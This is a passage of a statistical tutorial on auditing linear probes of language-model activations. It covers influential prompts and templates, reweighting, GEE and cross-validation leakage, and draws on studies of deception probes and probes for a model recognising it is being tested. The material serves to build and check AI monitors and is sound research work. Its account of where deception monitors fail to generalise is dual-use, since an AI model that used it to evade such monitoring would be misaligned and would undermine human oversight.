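Greedy search can still go wrong because it never removes an observation once it has chosen it. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an example with five points in which the most influential single point does not belong to the most influential set of three. In data from a loan trial in Mongolia, an early choice led the greedy search to worse sets for the rest of the run. In most of the paper's datasets, though, the search came close to the largest possible effect even when it picked different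 observations from those in the most influential set. Greedy search is therefore good enough for checking whether a few prompts could overturn a result, but the prompts it picks may not be the most influential ones.

Konrad and Kuschnig also found an exact method for regressions with one coefficient. The effect of deleting a set $S$ is the ratio

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in S}w_i}{\sum_{i\notin S}c_i},\qquad w_i=x_ir_i,\quad c_i=x_i^2$$

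where, for this formula only, $x_i$ is a single number, $r_i$ is an ordinary residual and $w_i$ is their product. For a guess $\eta$ at the largest ratio, the best set of size $k$ consists of the $k$ rows with the highest values of $w_i+\eta c_i$. The ratio for this set becomes the next guess, and the process stops when the set no longer changes. It took a median of three rounds in their speed tests, with up to a million rows.

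They leave clusters to future work, but the method extends easily to prompts. Because both sums are additive, $w_i$ and $c_i$ can be added up within each prompt, and the same method then selects the best $k$ prompts. The restriction to one coefficient is a much greater obstacle, since a probe has hundreds or thousands. A probe's loss is also not quadratic.

For a probe, a greedy search with the Newton step is therefore the most practical choice:

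- Merge near-duplicate prompts first.
- Remove the prompt with the largest effect in one direction, refit, and recalculate the effects of the others.
- Stop after a fixed share of the prompts, such as 1%, and plot the outcome after each removal.
- Repeat in the other direction, since different prompts may raise and lower the outcome.

If this search finds nothing, a damaging set may still exist. Freund and Hopkins stress in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2023) that finding one set whose removal reverses a result doesn't rule out a smaller one, so a full audit also needs a lower bound on the number of removals. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2024) develops algorithms with proven guarantees for linear models but leaves logistic regression for later work, so an audit of a probe can show that its fit is fragile but can't prove that it is robust.

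### Reading the flagged prompts

A flag means the probe would change if the prompt were missing. It is a reason to read the prompt, check its labels and look for copies, truncated text or a span that ends in the wrong place. The fix is to correct a wrong label and refit the probe, or to treat copies of a prompt as one group.

An influential prompt often contains no error. It may be the only example of an unusual but genuine case, such as a deceptive answer in a language that no other prompt uses. Deleting it would make the probe look more stable on the remaining data but remove the probe's only evidence about that case. Collecting more prompts of the same kind is a better response. Down-weighting is another option, but it changes what the probe estimates, and the weights should not depend on which prompts were flagged.

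Konrad and Kuschnig call influential sets diagnostic rather than prescriptive, because they can result from contamination, a poor model, differences between subgroups or a real signal. Broderick and colleagues found that a conclusion can depend on a tiny share of the data even when the model is correct, the dataset is large and there are no gross outliers. This sensitivity depends on how strong the effect is compared with the noise. Removing a few prompts may therefore erase a probe's narrow lead over a baseline, even if none of those prompts is faulty.

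They advise researchers to keep such results but to expect them to generalize less well to somewhat different populations. For a probe, that means reporting the results with and without the influential prompts and describing what those prompts contain. Similarly, the study of gene transcripts kept its unusual patient in the main analysis, reported both slopes, and warned that the data did not estimate the slope difference reliably.

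## Testing how much the probe depends on each template

A dataset may contain thousands of prompts but only a dozen templates, each accounting for a large share of the rows. Deleting a template can remove much of a class. The Newton step is least accurate for deletions like this, so a template audit uses exact refits. Hai and Li's bias data would need only eleven refits for each demographic dimension, one per sentence frame.

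### Refitting without each template

The audit repeats the same tests after a series of deletions:

1. Fit the probe to all the training data. Measure its AUC and its false-alarm rate on held-out texts from each template separately.
2. Delete one template and refit the probe. Run the tests again, both on the deleted template and on the others.
3. Put the template back, delete as many randomly chosen prompts with the same class balance, and refit. Repeat this with new random choices.
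4. Do the same for every other template, and then for groups of similar templates.

The random deletions show how much the results change because the probe has less training data. They should match the template deletion in everything except the wording removed. In the bias data, deleting one profession frame removes 44 contrastive pairs, one for each profession. A good comparison also removes one pair per profession but picks the frame at random for each. Both deletions leave every profession with four pairs, so a consistent difference between their effects comes from the frame's wording, unless the marker pairs are spread unevenly over the frames.

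Some templates are used for only one subject. In the hallucination data of Obeso and colleagues, for example, only the questions about court cases use the legal wording. No random deletion can match the content of those questions, so the audit measures the combined effect of wording and subject.

The number of random deletions affects how often a template is flagged by chance. With 19 deletions, a template whose wording makes no difference has a 1 in 20 chance of showing a larger effect than any of them. If an audit tested eleven such templates and the comparisons were independent, at least one would do so about 43% of the time. With 99 random deletions, this falls to about 10%.

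Suppose the audit gives these AUCs for a template T:

| Held-out texts | All training data | Without T | Without as many random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| From T | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| From the other templates | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The probe needs examples from T to work on texts from T, but those examples make it slightly worse on texts from the other templates. Testing only on T, or only on the other templates, would show just one of these effects.

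A probe can score well on familiar wording and much worse on other wording. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained deception probes on Llama 3.1 8B with an honest and a deceptive system prompt. The best of their five probes reached an AUC of 1.000 on new facts in the same format. On AI Liar, a test set in which again only the system prompt differs between honest and deceptive examples, the best AUC was 0.992. On Roleplaying, where the answers differ instead, it was 0.706. Roleplaying also uses different scenarios, so the format may not explain the whole drop.

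The audit includes the false-alarm rate because a probe can rank texts well within a template and still give all of them scores that are too high or too low. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports a larger experiment, which trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B using 28 of 29 datasets and tested them on the remaining one. On one dataset, APIGenMT, all five types of probe had an accuracy below 3% at the usual threshold of 0.5. On the seven datasets that contain both classes, which the AUC requires, one type of probe, a small neural network, had an average AUC of 0.844 within the held-out datasets but only 0.747 when their scores were pooled. The same score meant different things in different datasets, which is a serious problem for a monitor with a single threshold.

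Changes in the coefficients are harder to interpret than changes in the scores. For a classifier of malicious prompts, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) divides each coefficient after the deletion of a dataset by its original value, and takes the smallest ratio over all datasets:

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If $r_j$ is close to 1, the coefficient does not depend on any one dataset. If it is close to zero or negative, the feature helps prediction only when a particular dataset is in the training data. Some of these features identify a dataset, for example by its email formatting. Others occur in many datasets and in both classes, but the class they predict depends on which datasets are in the training data.

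The ratio suits the features in that paper, which come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as more interpretable features. It suits raw activations less well, because a single coordinate rarely has a clear meaning and dividing by a coefficient near zero gives extreme values. The minimum also does not reflect coefficients that grow after a deletion. For an ordinary probe, the correlation between the old and new scores on held-out texts is a simpler measure.

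### When a template is influential

A template changes the probe a lot if it has high leverage and its own rows favour a different probe from the one that the remaining rows favour. In least squares this relationship is exact. MacKinnon and colleagues derive it for a regression with one feature and a separate intercept for each cluster. Let $\hat\theta_g$ be the coefficient estimated from template $g$ alone and $\hat\theta^{(g)}$ the coefficient estimated without it. The estimate from all the data is then an average of the separate estimates, weighted by leverage:

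$$\hat\theta=\sum_g L_g\hat\theta_g,\qquad L_g=\frac{m_gs_g^2}{\sum_h m_hs_h^2}$$

Here $m_g$ is the number of rows in the template and $s_g^2$ is the variance of the feature within it. Doubling the variance raises the leverage as much as doubling the number of rows, so a template's size is an unreliable guide to its leverage. For example, in data on 72 retail markets that MacKinnon and colleagues reanalysed, the three largest markets had fairly low leverage on the coefficient of interest.

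The deletion effect is the leverage multiplied by the gap between the two estimates:

$$\hat\theta^{(g)}-\hat\theta=L_g\big(\hat\theta^{(g)}-\hat\theta_g\big)$$

For three hypothetical templates and an overall estimate of 0.80, this gives:

| Template | Leverage | Estimate from this template | Estimate from the others | Deletion effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.10 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
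| C | 0.1 | −0.40 | 0.93 | +0.13 |

Template A supplies half of the information, but deleting it leaves the estimate unchanged because the other templates give the same value on average. Deleting template C, which has a fifth of A's leverage, moves the estimate by 0.13 because its own estimate is in the opposite direction from the others.

With many coefficients, a matrix takes the place of the single weight. In the notation for a deleted group, let $S_g=H^{-1}U^\top U$. For least squares,

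$$\hat\theta=S_g\hat\theta_g+(I-S_g)\hat\theta^{(g)}$$

so the deletion effect is $S_g(\hat\theta^{(g)}-\hat\theta_g)$. The trace of $S_g$ is the template's total leverage, and its nonzero eigenvalues are those of the group leverage matrix. A template can therefore dominate the probe in one direction and hardly matter in another. The equation also holds with an L2 penalty if $\hat\theta_g$ is the template's unpenalised fit.

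For a logistic probe the equation is only approximate, because the row weights differ between the fits. An unpenalised fit to one template may not exist, since the template's rows are often perfectly separable. A practical substitute is to fit a penalised probe to each template alone and calculate its AUC on every other template. A template that transfers poorly in both directions and has high leverage is likely to be influential.

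Published comparisons suggest that different templates often produce different probes. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studied directions meant to show whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. It combined each of six ways of presenting a text as a test with each of six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, giving 36 pairs of framings around identical task text. Each direction was the difference between two average activations and was not fitted by logistic regression.

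Two directions calculated from different halves of the texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 when they came from the same pair of framings. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of only 0.3749, an angle of about 68°. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in direction to a component common to all the pairs, 39.9% to the test framing and 31.5% to the ordinary-use framing. With these shares, two pairs with no framing in common would have a cosine of only about 0.27. More texts would not have made the directions from different pairs more similar, because a single text already gave almost the same direction as the full set (a cosine of 0.9925).

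In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found a similar contrast with logistic regression. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, such as "The city of Paris is in France." In one template the statement stood alone, and in another it followed the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two probes were almost perpendicular. But probes trained with differently worded questions were closely aligned with one another. If a dataset combined all these templates, deleting the bare statements could change the probe a lot, while deleting one question template would probably change it very little.

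### Deleting similar templates together

Measuring how much the probe depends on questions requires deleting all of them together. Deleting only one would have a small effect even if questions were important, because the others would keep the probe's direction nearly the same. Near-duplicate prompts mask each other's influence in much the same way.

Grouping templates by similar wording can miss some that affect the probe in the same way. Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate deception probe with each pair of system prompts and correlated the probes' scores on the evaluation texts. Probes for white lies, exaggeration, evasion, tricks, forgery and false alarms had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97, although their prompts describe quite different behaviour. The probe for invented sources was not in any group. Grouping templates by how strongly their probes' scores correlate would therefore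 find redundancy that a reader might not notice.

Eleven sentence frames make only 55 pairs, so it is feasible to delete each pair in turn. Each deletion needs to be compared with removing the same number of randomly chosen examples, because removing two frames removes about twice as much data as removing one.

### Fixed settings first, new settings second

In the first round of refits, the penalty $\lambda$, the standardisation of the activations and the layer should stay the same, so that any change in the probe comes from the deleted rows. The deleted template still has some influence, though, because its rows helped determine those settings.

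The second round chooses all three settings again without any data from the template. This can matter for the choice of layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities, and from layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B onwards, the probes separated true plain statements from false ones almost perfectly. But in layers 4 to 10, they ranked negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" almost exactly backwards, with an AUC near 0. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same data worked on both forms.

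If a dataset contains both affirmative and negated statements and the audit deletes the negated ones, layer 4 looks as good as any later layer on the rest. A developer could then easily choose a layer at which the probe fails on negation. Refitting the probe at the original layer would not reveal this risk. If choosing the settings again changes the results much more than refitting with the original settings, the template matters mainly through the choice of settings.

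### The effect of system prompts on deception probes

The 2,000 deception probes of Natarajan and colleagues show how large the effect of template wording can be. The full breakdown of the variance in their AUCs includes the layer and the choice of tokens:

| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
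| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Remainder | 23.6% | 18.4% |

The shares depend on which options were compared. The Gemma 2 9B comparison used only three layers, all from the middle or later part of the model, and adding very early layers would probably have raised the share for layers. The system prompts varied much more. Of the 57 generated pairs, 16 describe particular kinds of deception, 34 express honesty and dishonesty in different ways, and seven are controls for behaviour such as joking or role play. If the comparison included the controls, they would have raised the share for system prompts, because they were not meant to detect deception. However, a second, much larger model gave a similar result, so the dominance of system prompts is unlikely to be an accident of one model.

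Natarajan and colleagues then fixed the other factors and tested the Gemma probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest answers:

| Choice of system prompts | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Default pair | 0.689 |
| Best single pair, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best pair for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last figure is too optimistic as a forecast because they selected each pair using the same test results they report. The highest of many noisy AUCs tends to be higher than the true AUC of the probe that produced it. About 30% of the gain over the default also comes from one dataset, made up of questions where a model has a motive to lie about facts it knows. On that dataset, the default pair had an AUC of 0.374, worse than chance, and a pair about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697.

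The middle figure has a smaller problem. The validation data consisted of 50 examples from each of three of the ten datasets. Natarajan and colleagues excluded these examples from the final tests, but one of the three datasets, AI Liar, has only 54 examples, which would leave four for testing.

Two further checks suggest that part of the gain from matching prompts to datasets is real. The pair that ranked first on one half of a dataset also ranked first on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance. On 12 of 16 synthetic datasets, each about one kind of deception, the pair written for that kind beat the default.

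These results come from swapping one template for another, not from deleting one. When a dataset has only one template, that template has all the weight in the weighted average, so rewording it can change the entire average. In a pool of 57 pairs, the average weight would be 1/57, or less than 2%. Single-pair probes can therefore differ greatly even if a pooled probe barely changes when any one pair is removed.

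### Leaving out one pair of system prompts at a time

A direct test would pool the 57 prompt pairs and leave out one pair at a time. It would need little new material, since the prompts are in the paper's appendix and the standard set has about 200 facts. Combining each fact with both prompts in each pair would give about 22,800 rows. Gemma 2 9B has activations of length 3,584, so the pooled probe would have roughly six rows per coefficient.

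- **Training and test data.** Hold out a quarter of the facts from every pair. This leaves about 17,100 training rows, 300 for each pair.
- **Deletions.** Refit the probe without each pair in turn. As a comparison, take each training fact and delete its honest and deceptive rows from one randomly chosen pair, which also removes 300 rows.
- **Tests.** Use the held-out facts with the deleted pair, the same facts with the other pairs, and the ten deception datasets.
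- **Joint deletions.** Remove the six pairs with highly correlated probes together, and then each of the other groups.
- **Controls.** Repeat the analysis without the seven control pairs, because jokes and role play would give the deceptive class a different meaning.

If deleting any single pair barely changes the probe's performance on the ten datasets but deleting a group changes it a lot, the probe depends on something that several pairs share. If a few pairs each have a large effect when deleted, it would be worth reading those prompts and writing more like them. The experiment would also show whether a pooled probe beats the default pair's 0.689. It could do worse if the pairs produce directions that partly cancel.

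### Templates that determine the label

Every pair in that test contains both classes. If a single template supplies all the examples of one class, deleting it leaves only the other class, so the probe has no classes to separate. MacKinnon and colleagues describe the same problem in a regression where only one cluster received a treatment. Without that cluster, the regression cannot estimate the treatment's effect.

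Having several templates for each class makes it possible to refit the probe without one of them, but this cannot fully separate the template from the concept when each template always goes with one label. Suppose three templates produce all the deceptive examples and three others produce all the honest ones. After one is deleted, each of the remaining five still goes with a single label, so the probe can still rely on wording. If the refitted probe correctly classifies texts from the deleted template, that is some evidence that it detects deception, but the result could also come from phrases that the deceptive templates share and the honest ones lack.

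In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset with this structure. They ran 750 tasks through Qwen3-14B, 250 for each of three kinds of reasoning. The deductive tasks all came from the benchmark LogiQA 2.0, the inductive ones from ARC-Challenge, and the abductive ones, which ask for the best explanation, from αNLI. A logistic regression on the last input token's activation at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy in cross-validation. It necessarily identified the benchmark equally well, because each kind of reasoning was drawn from a single, different benchmark.

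They then used ridge regression to predict the activations from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. After they subtracted these predictions from the activations, the probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They conclude that the task format accounts for the entire separation.

The drop cannot support that conclusion. Predicting activations from the benchmark amounts to averaging them within each benchmark, and subtracting those averages leaves the three classes with nearly the same mean. A logistic regression on balanced classes with identical means has slopes of zero, however far apart the means were originally. Accuracy would therefore have fallen to chance even if the model represented the three kinds of reasoning perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove genuine signal, and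 suggest that future work remove only the effects of the number of options and the response length.

Their other checks on the format are also inconclusive. A probe restricted to the 500 tasks with four options was still almost perfect, so the number of options is not the only difference between the kinds of task. But these tasks come from LogiQA and ARC, which differ in subject and style as well as in reasoning. A classifier that knows only the number of options could reach 66.7% accuracy, because it could identify all the αNLI tasks, the only ones with two options, and guess between the other two kinds. They report only chance accuracy, 33.3%, for this classifier, yet take it as a sign that the number helps. The study shows that 100% accuracy on such data is no evidence of separate kinds of reasoning, but leaves open whether the model represents them.

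New data can break the link between template and label. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* does this by crossing two formats with two contexts:

| | Test prompts | Prompts from ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT requests that another model rewrote |
| Casual format | Opening lines of MuTual dialogues | ShareGPT requests |

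The standard probe was trained on only two of these cells, the benchmark questions and the original ShareGPT requests. It misclassified almost all of the rewritten requests as tests and classified none of the MuTual lines as tests. When trained on all four cells, the probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and classified all of the MuTual lines correctly. Each format now occurs with both labels, so deleting either format still leaves examples of both classes.

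However, the source of the text still determines the label, because every prompt from ordinary use began as a ShareGPT request and no test prompt did. The improved figures also come from held-out prompts in the same four cells, so they cannot show whether the probe detects tests in general or only these sources. The probe classified none of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as tests, which is a reason to doubt that it detects tests in general.

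A useful next step would be to delete MMLU, ARC and GSM8K one at a time and test the probe on the deleted benchmark. Deleting MuTual would bring back much of the original problem, because it is the only source of test prompts in a casual format.

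## Refitting the probe so that large groups do not dominate

An audit shows which prompts and templates the probe depends on. Some of that dependence comes only from size, because a 400-token answer counts 20 times as much in the loss as a 20-token answer. Whether this is a problem depends on what the probe is for, so it helps to define the target before choosing a refitting method.

### Typical tokens, prompts and templates

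Medical statisticians face the same choice in trials that assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, describe a fictional trial with three clusters of 10 people, where the treatment effect is 5, and three clusters of 100 people, where it is 1. The average effect is 1.4 over people and 3 over clusters, and both figures are correct. A programme to reduce hospital deaths calls for the average over patients, while a programme to change how doctors prescribe antibiotics may call for the average over doctors.

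A probe has three natural targets. They differ in how one would draw a random test case, and each implies a weight $c_i$ for every token in the training loss,

$$L(\theta)=\sum_i c_i\,\ell_i(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy of row $i$. Here $n_g$ is the number of tokens in prompt $g$, and $P_t$ is the number of prompts from template $t$.

| Target | How to draw a case | Weight $c_i$ | Sum of all weights |
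|---|---|---|---|
| Typical token | Any token | $1$ | Number of tokens |
| Typical prompt | A prompt, then one of its tokens | $1/n_g$ | Number of prompts |
| Typical template | A template, then a prompt, then a token | $1/(P_t\,n_g)$ | Number of templates |

Weighting every token equally may suit a monitor that highlights suspicious words as they appear, because it makes one decision per token. A monitor that decides once per conversation needs each prompt weighted equally. Weighting each template equally suits a probe that will be used on wording its developers did not write, although a dozen templates are a small sample of all possible wording.

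### 50 long prompts among 950 short ones

Suppose a dataset has 50 prompts of 400 tokens and 950 prompts of 20 tokens. The long prompts are 5% of the dataset's prompts, but they supply 20,000 of the 39,000 loss terms, or 51%. Weighting each token by $1/n_g$, where $n_g$ is the number of tokens in its prompt, gives every prompt a total weight of 1 and reduces the long prompts' share of the weight to 5%. If those 50 prompts were also the only ones from one of ten templates, weighting the templates equally would raise their share to 10%.

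For a simple mean, the weights usually improve precision even though they nearly ignore 20,000 tokens. This follows from the variance formula with within-group correlation $\rho$, assuming that long and short prompts have the same true mean. At $\rho=0.1$, the unweighted mean is as precise as one from about 1,740 independent tokens, and the weighted mean is as precise as one from about 7,000. The unweighted mean is more precise only if $\rho$ is below about 0.005. Tokens from one text are almost always more correlated than that, so for these prompt lengths the weights should improve precision as well as keep long prompts from dominating.

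Weighting templates equally carries a larger risk. If one template has 2 prompts and another has 200, each prompt in the small template gets 100 times the weight of a prompt in the large one, and a single wrong label affects half of the small template's total weight. Merging tiny templates with similar ones before computing the weights reduces this risk.

Balancing templates can also change the mix of topics. In the bias data of Hai and Li, the five profession frames supply 440 of the 680 marked sentences, and the six trait and activity frames supply 40 each. Weighting each frame equally would reduce the profession sentences' share of the total weight from 65% to 45%. Because this shift is a side effect of balancing, it is worth tabulating topics as well as templates after weighting.

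### Averaging each prompt into one row

Averaging replaces a prompt's tokens with their mean activation $\bar x_g$ and a single label. Every prompt then counts once, the dataset shrinks, and the dependence between tokens disappears from the loss. It resembles weighting by $1/n_g$, but the two fits differ. Expanding the weighted loss of one prompt around its mean activation gives

$$\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(y_g,\theta^\top x_i)\approx \ell(y_g,\theta^\top\bar x_g)+\frac12\,\bar p_g(1-\bar p_g)\,\theta^\top S_g\,\theta$$

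where $S_g$ is the covariance of the activations within the prompt and $\bar p_g$ is the fitted probability at the mean. The first term on the right is the loss after averaging. The second acts as an extra penalty on directions in which the tokens of one prompt differ. A probe fitted to weighted tokens therefore gives steadier scores from token to token, while a probe fitted to averages has no reason to avoid those directions.

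The difference matters when developers train a probe on averages and then apply it to single tokens, which vary much more. Averaging also dilutes a brief signal. If deception shifts the activations of only 5 tokens out of 400, the mean shifts by 1.25% as much as those 5 activations do.

Averaging requires one label per prompt. When labels vary within an answer, one can average the tokens with each label separately, which gives up to two rows per prompt but discards the exact position of each label.

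### When length is related to the label

Statisticians call group size informative when it is associated with the outcomes in the group. The three targets then give different probes even with unlimited data. According to Kahan and colleagues, an average difference depends on the target only if the effect itself varies with group size. An odds ratio also depends on the target when outcomes differ between small and large groups, even if the effect is the same. The coefficients of a logistic regression are logarithms of odds ratios, so the same applies to a logistic probe.

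Suppose 40 of the 50 long prompts and half of the short ones have label 1. Label 1 then covers 65% of the tokens but only 51.5% of the prompts. If an activation had no information about the label, the fitted log-odds would be 0.64 with token weights and 0.06 with prompt weights, so an alarm threshold chosen for one probe would be wrong for the other.

Such links are common in practice. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a small reasoning model would answer correctly. On school mathematics problems, features of the answer's length alone reached an AUC of 0.687, compared with 0.745 for the hidden states. Some of length's predictive power came from the limit on answer length. In a rerun on other problems, many of the answers marked wrong had been cut off at the original limit of 224 new tokens. At that limit, 60.6%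 of all answers counted as correct, while at 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that a program could parse were correct.

Weighting each token by $1/n_g$ keeps long prompts from counting more than short ones, but leaves the association between length and label in place. A probe can still use that association, because activations carry information about position and the average over 400 positions differs from the average over 20. Removing it requires matching the lengths of the two classes or reading the same number of tokens from every text. Fitting a classifier on length alone shows how much of the probe's performance length could explain.

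### Modelling the correlation between tokens

Generalised estimating equations (GEE) keep every token and describe how the tokens of a group are correlated. The equations, as *Simultaneous inference for multiple marginal generalized estimating equation models* sets them out, use a working covariance $V_g=\phi\,W_g^{1/2}R_gW_g^{1/2}$ for each group, where $R_g$ is an assumed correlation matrix and $\phi$ is a scale factor. Setting $\phi=1$ and adding the probe's L2 penalty gives, in the notation for a deleted group,

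$$\sum_g U_g^\top R_g^{-1}r_g=\lambda\theta$$

With $R_g=I$, this is the ordinary probe. *ClusterBootstrap*, which describes an R package for grouped data, likewise notes that the independence choice gives the same coefficients as an ordinary regression. The usual alternative is an exchangeable correlation, which assumes the same $\rho$ between any two tokens of a prompt. If the tokens have identical activations and labels, $R_g^{-1}$ divides each token's contribution by the design effect, so a prompt's total weight is

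$$\frac{n_g}{1+(n_g-1)\rho}$$

GEE therefore falls between token weights and prompt weights, and $\rho$ decides where.

| Fit | Share of the 50 long prompts |
|---|---|
| Equal token weights, or GEE with $\rho=0$ | 51% |
| GEE with $\rho=0.01$ | 20% |
| GEE with $\rho=0.1$ | 6.9% |
| GEE with $\rho=0.9$ | 5.0% |
| Weights of $1/n_g$ | 5.0% |

These weights are efficient if group size is uninformative and the assumed correlation is roughly right. Kahan and colleagues show that when size is informative, the result estimates neither the average over members nor the average over groups, and more data do not correct this. *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* advises against any working correlation other than independence in that case.

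The choice can change a published conclusion. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* analysed one trial in several ways and obtained odds ratios from 1.38 to 1.83, depending on the target. For one fixed target, the odds ratio was 1.65 with independence (p = 0.04) and 1.57 with exchangeable GEE (p = 0.06). *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials* reviewed published trials and found 37 that relied on exchangeable GEE or mixed models, only one of which added an analysis that allows for informative cluster size.

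Token activations vary within a prompt, which creates another difficulty. The exchangeable $R_g^{-1}$ multiplies differences between the tokens of one prompt by $1/(1-\rho)$ and the component they share by $1/(1+(n_g-1)\rho)$. For 400 tokens and $\rho=0.1$, these factors are 1.11 and 0.024, so comparisons within the prompt get about 45 times as much weight as comparisons with other prompts. The two kinds of comparison can give different results. An activation that reflects an obscure topic may predict which answers contain invented names but be useless for finding the invented name within an answer. *Repeated Measures Regression in Laboratory, Clinical and Environmental Research* found dozens of papers, including some by its own authors, that ignored this distinction.

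If every token has its prompt's label, the heavily weighted part of the equations favours a probe that gives all tokens of a prompt the same score. This is reasonable if the signal is spread across the whole text, but harmful if only a few tokens carry it.

For most probes, assuming independence and setting explicit weights is the better choice. This makes the estimation target clear and works with any program for penalised logistic regression. Within-group correlation still affects the standard errors.

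### Template intercepts

A mixed model gives each template an intercept of its own:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\theta^\top x_i+b_{t(i)},\qquad b_t\sim N(0,\tau^2)$$

The intercept $b_t$ absorbs any imbalance between the labels in a template's rows, so $\theta$ is fitted to the differences that remain within templates. This helps when each template contains both classes but the proportions vary between templates. A simple approximation is to add one 0/1 column per template to the activations and penalise each added column's coefficient with strength $1/\tau^2$.

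The model assumes that all templates share the same $\theta$ and differ only in their intercepts, and that the intercepts are unrelated to the activations. Both assumptions are doubtful for probes. The template experiments showed that different wording often produces different directions, and the activations almost certainly encode the template. Adding intercepts also doesn't stop a large template from dominating $\theta$, because that template's rows still contribute most of the loss.

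Fitting a separate intercept for each template fails when the template determines the label. The intercept can then predict the label without the activations, and it would grow without limit unless penalized. Intercepts for single prompts fail in the same way when all tokens in a prompt have the same label.

A new template has no fitted intercept. Setting its intercept to zero preserves the ranking of texts within that template but makes the probabilities too extreme, because it ignores how much intercepts vary between templates. A standard approximation corrects for this by multiplying the log-odds by $1/\sqrt{1+0.346\,\tau^2}$, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the intercepts. For $\tau=2$, this factor is 0.65.

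### Why a new unit needs a new penalty

Repeating every row $m$ times multiplies the cross-entropy by $m$ and leaves the penalty alone:

$$m\sum_i\ell_i(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2=m\left[\sum_i\ell_i(\theta)+\frac{\lambda/m}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2\right]$$

The factor $m$ outside the brackets does not move the minimum, so this fit is identical to fitting each row once with a penalty of $\lambda/m$.

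Duplicate rows can make a probe far more confident without adding any information. In the earlier example of 100 perfectly separated rows with $\lambda=0.01$, the single fitted coefficient is 7.23. With 20 copies of each row, it rises to 9.91, and the probability that the probe assigns to the wrong label falls from 0.07% to 0.005%.

Tokens from the same prompt are imperfect copies of one another, and weighting by $1/n_g$ or averaging within each prompt removes the extra weight these copies add. In the dataset with long and short prompts, the total weight falls from 39,000 to 1,000, so the same $\lambda$ gives a penalty that is effectively 39 times as strong. If the two fits were compared at one $\lambda$, their differences would mostly reflect the stronger penalty. With ten templates, each given a total weight of 1, the factor would be 3,900.

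The effect of multiplying all sample weights by a constant $b$ depends on the software. scikit-learn's *Linear Models* states that this is equivalent to multiplying C by $b$. The R package glmnet divides the loss by the number of rows, and its Python version rescales the weights to sum to that number, so the constant has no effect there.

Multiplying the weights by 39 makes them average 1 per token, so the total weight is the same as in the unweighted fit. Each token then has a weight of 0.0975 in a long prompt and 1.95 in a short one. This scaling is a sensible starting point for the search over $\lambda$, but the best value may still change because the weighted data contain a different amount of information. The activations also need to be standardised with the same weights. Otherwise the long prompts still determine the mean and scale of every coordinate, and therefore how strongly the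 penalty acts on it.

### Choosing the penalty and the layer

Cross-validation fits the probe on some folds of the data and tests it on the others. Every group must stay within one fold. The scikit-learn class *GroupKFold* does this and puts each group in the test data exactly once.

With random folds, tokens from one prompt can appear in both the training and test folds. A weakly penalised probe can then use features specific to that prompt to predict its label, so the search for $\lambda$ tends to choose too small a value. This leak can also produce a high score when the activations contain no relevant signal. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) includes a control in which two models had received irrelevant training, so there should have been little signal to detect. The probe's AUC was close to 1.0 because identical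 activation vectors were in both the training and test folds. Keeping duplicates in the same fold removed the leak.

Splitting up contrastive pairs can cause the opposite error, a held-out accuracy that is too low. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on two versions of each question-answering example, one with text that conflicts with what the model has learned and one without the conflict. A random split by row often put one version in the training data and the other in the test data. At layer 8, held-out accuracy was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the data were split by example, so that both versions stayed together, it was 0.56.

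The score is low because the two versions are similar. Each training row pulls the probe's output for similar activations towards its own label, but the most similar activation in the test data belongs to its partner, which has the opposite label. With such data, fitting closely would lower the probe's score on a random split, so using that split to choose $\lambda$ would probably give too large a value.

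The distortion was worst where the probe had little to detect. Choosing a layer by leaky accuracy still led to layer 20, where accuracy with the correct split was 0.88, about the highest of any layer. But Yen rejects this way of choosing a layer, and it could easily lead to a wrong choice on a dataset with a weaker signal. Even choosing with the correct split missed the layer that worked best on new data. On a later task that contrasted recalled dates with copied ones, the AUC was 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28, where accuracy on the original data was only 0.82. Developers who intend to use a probe on another kind of text need some of that text in the validation data.

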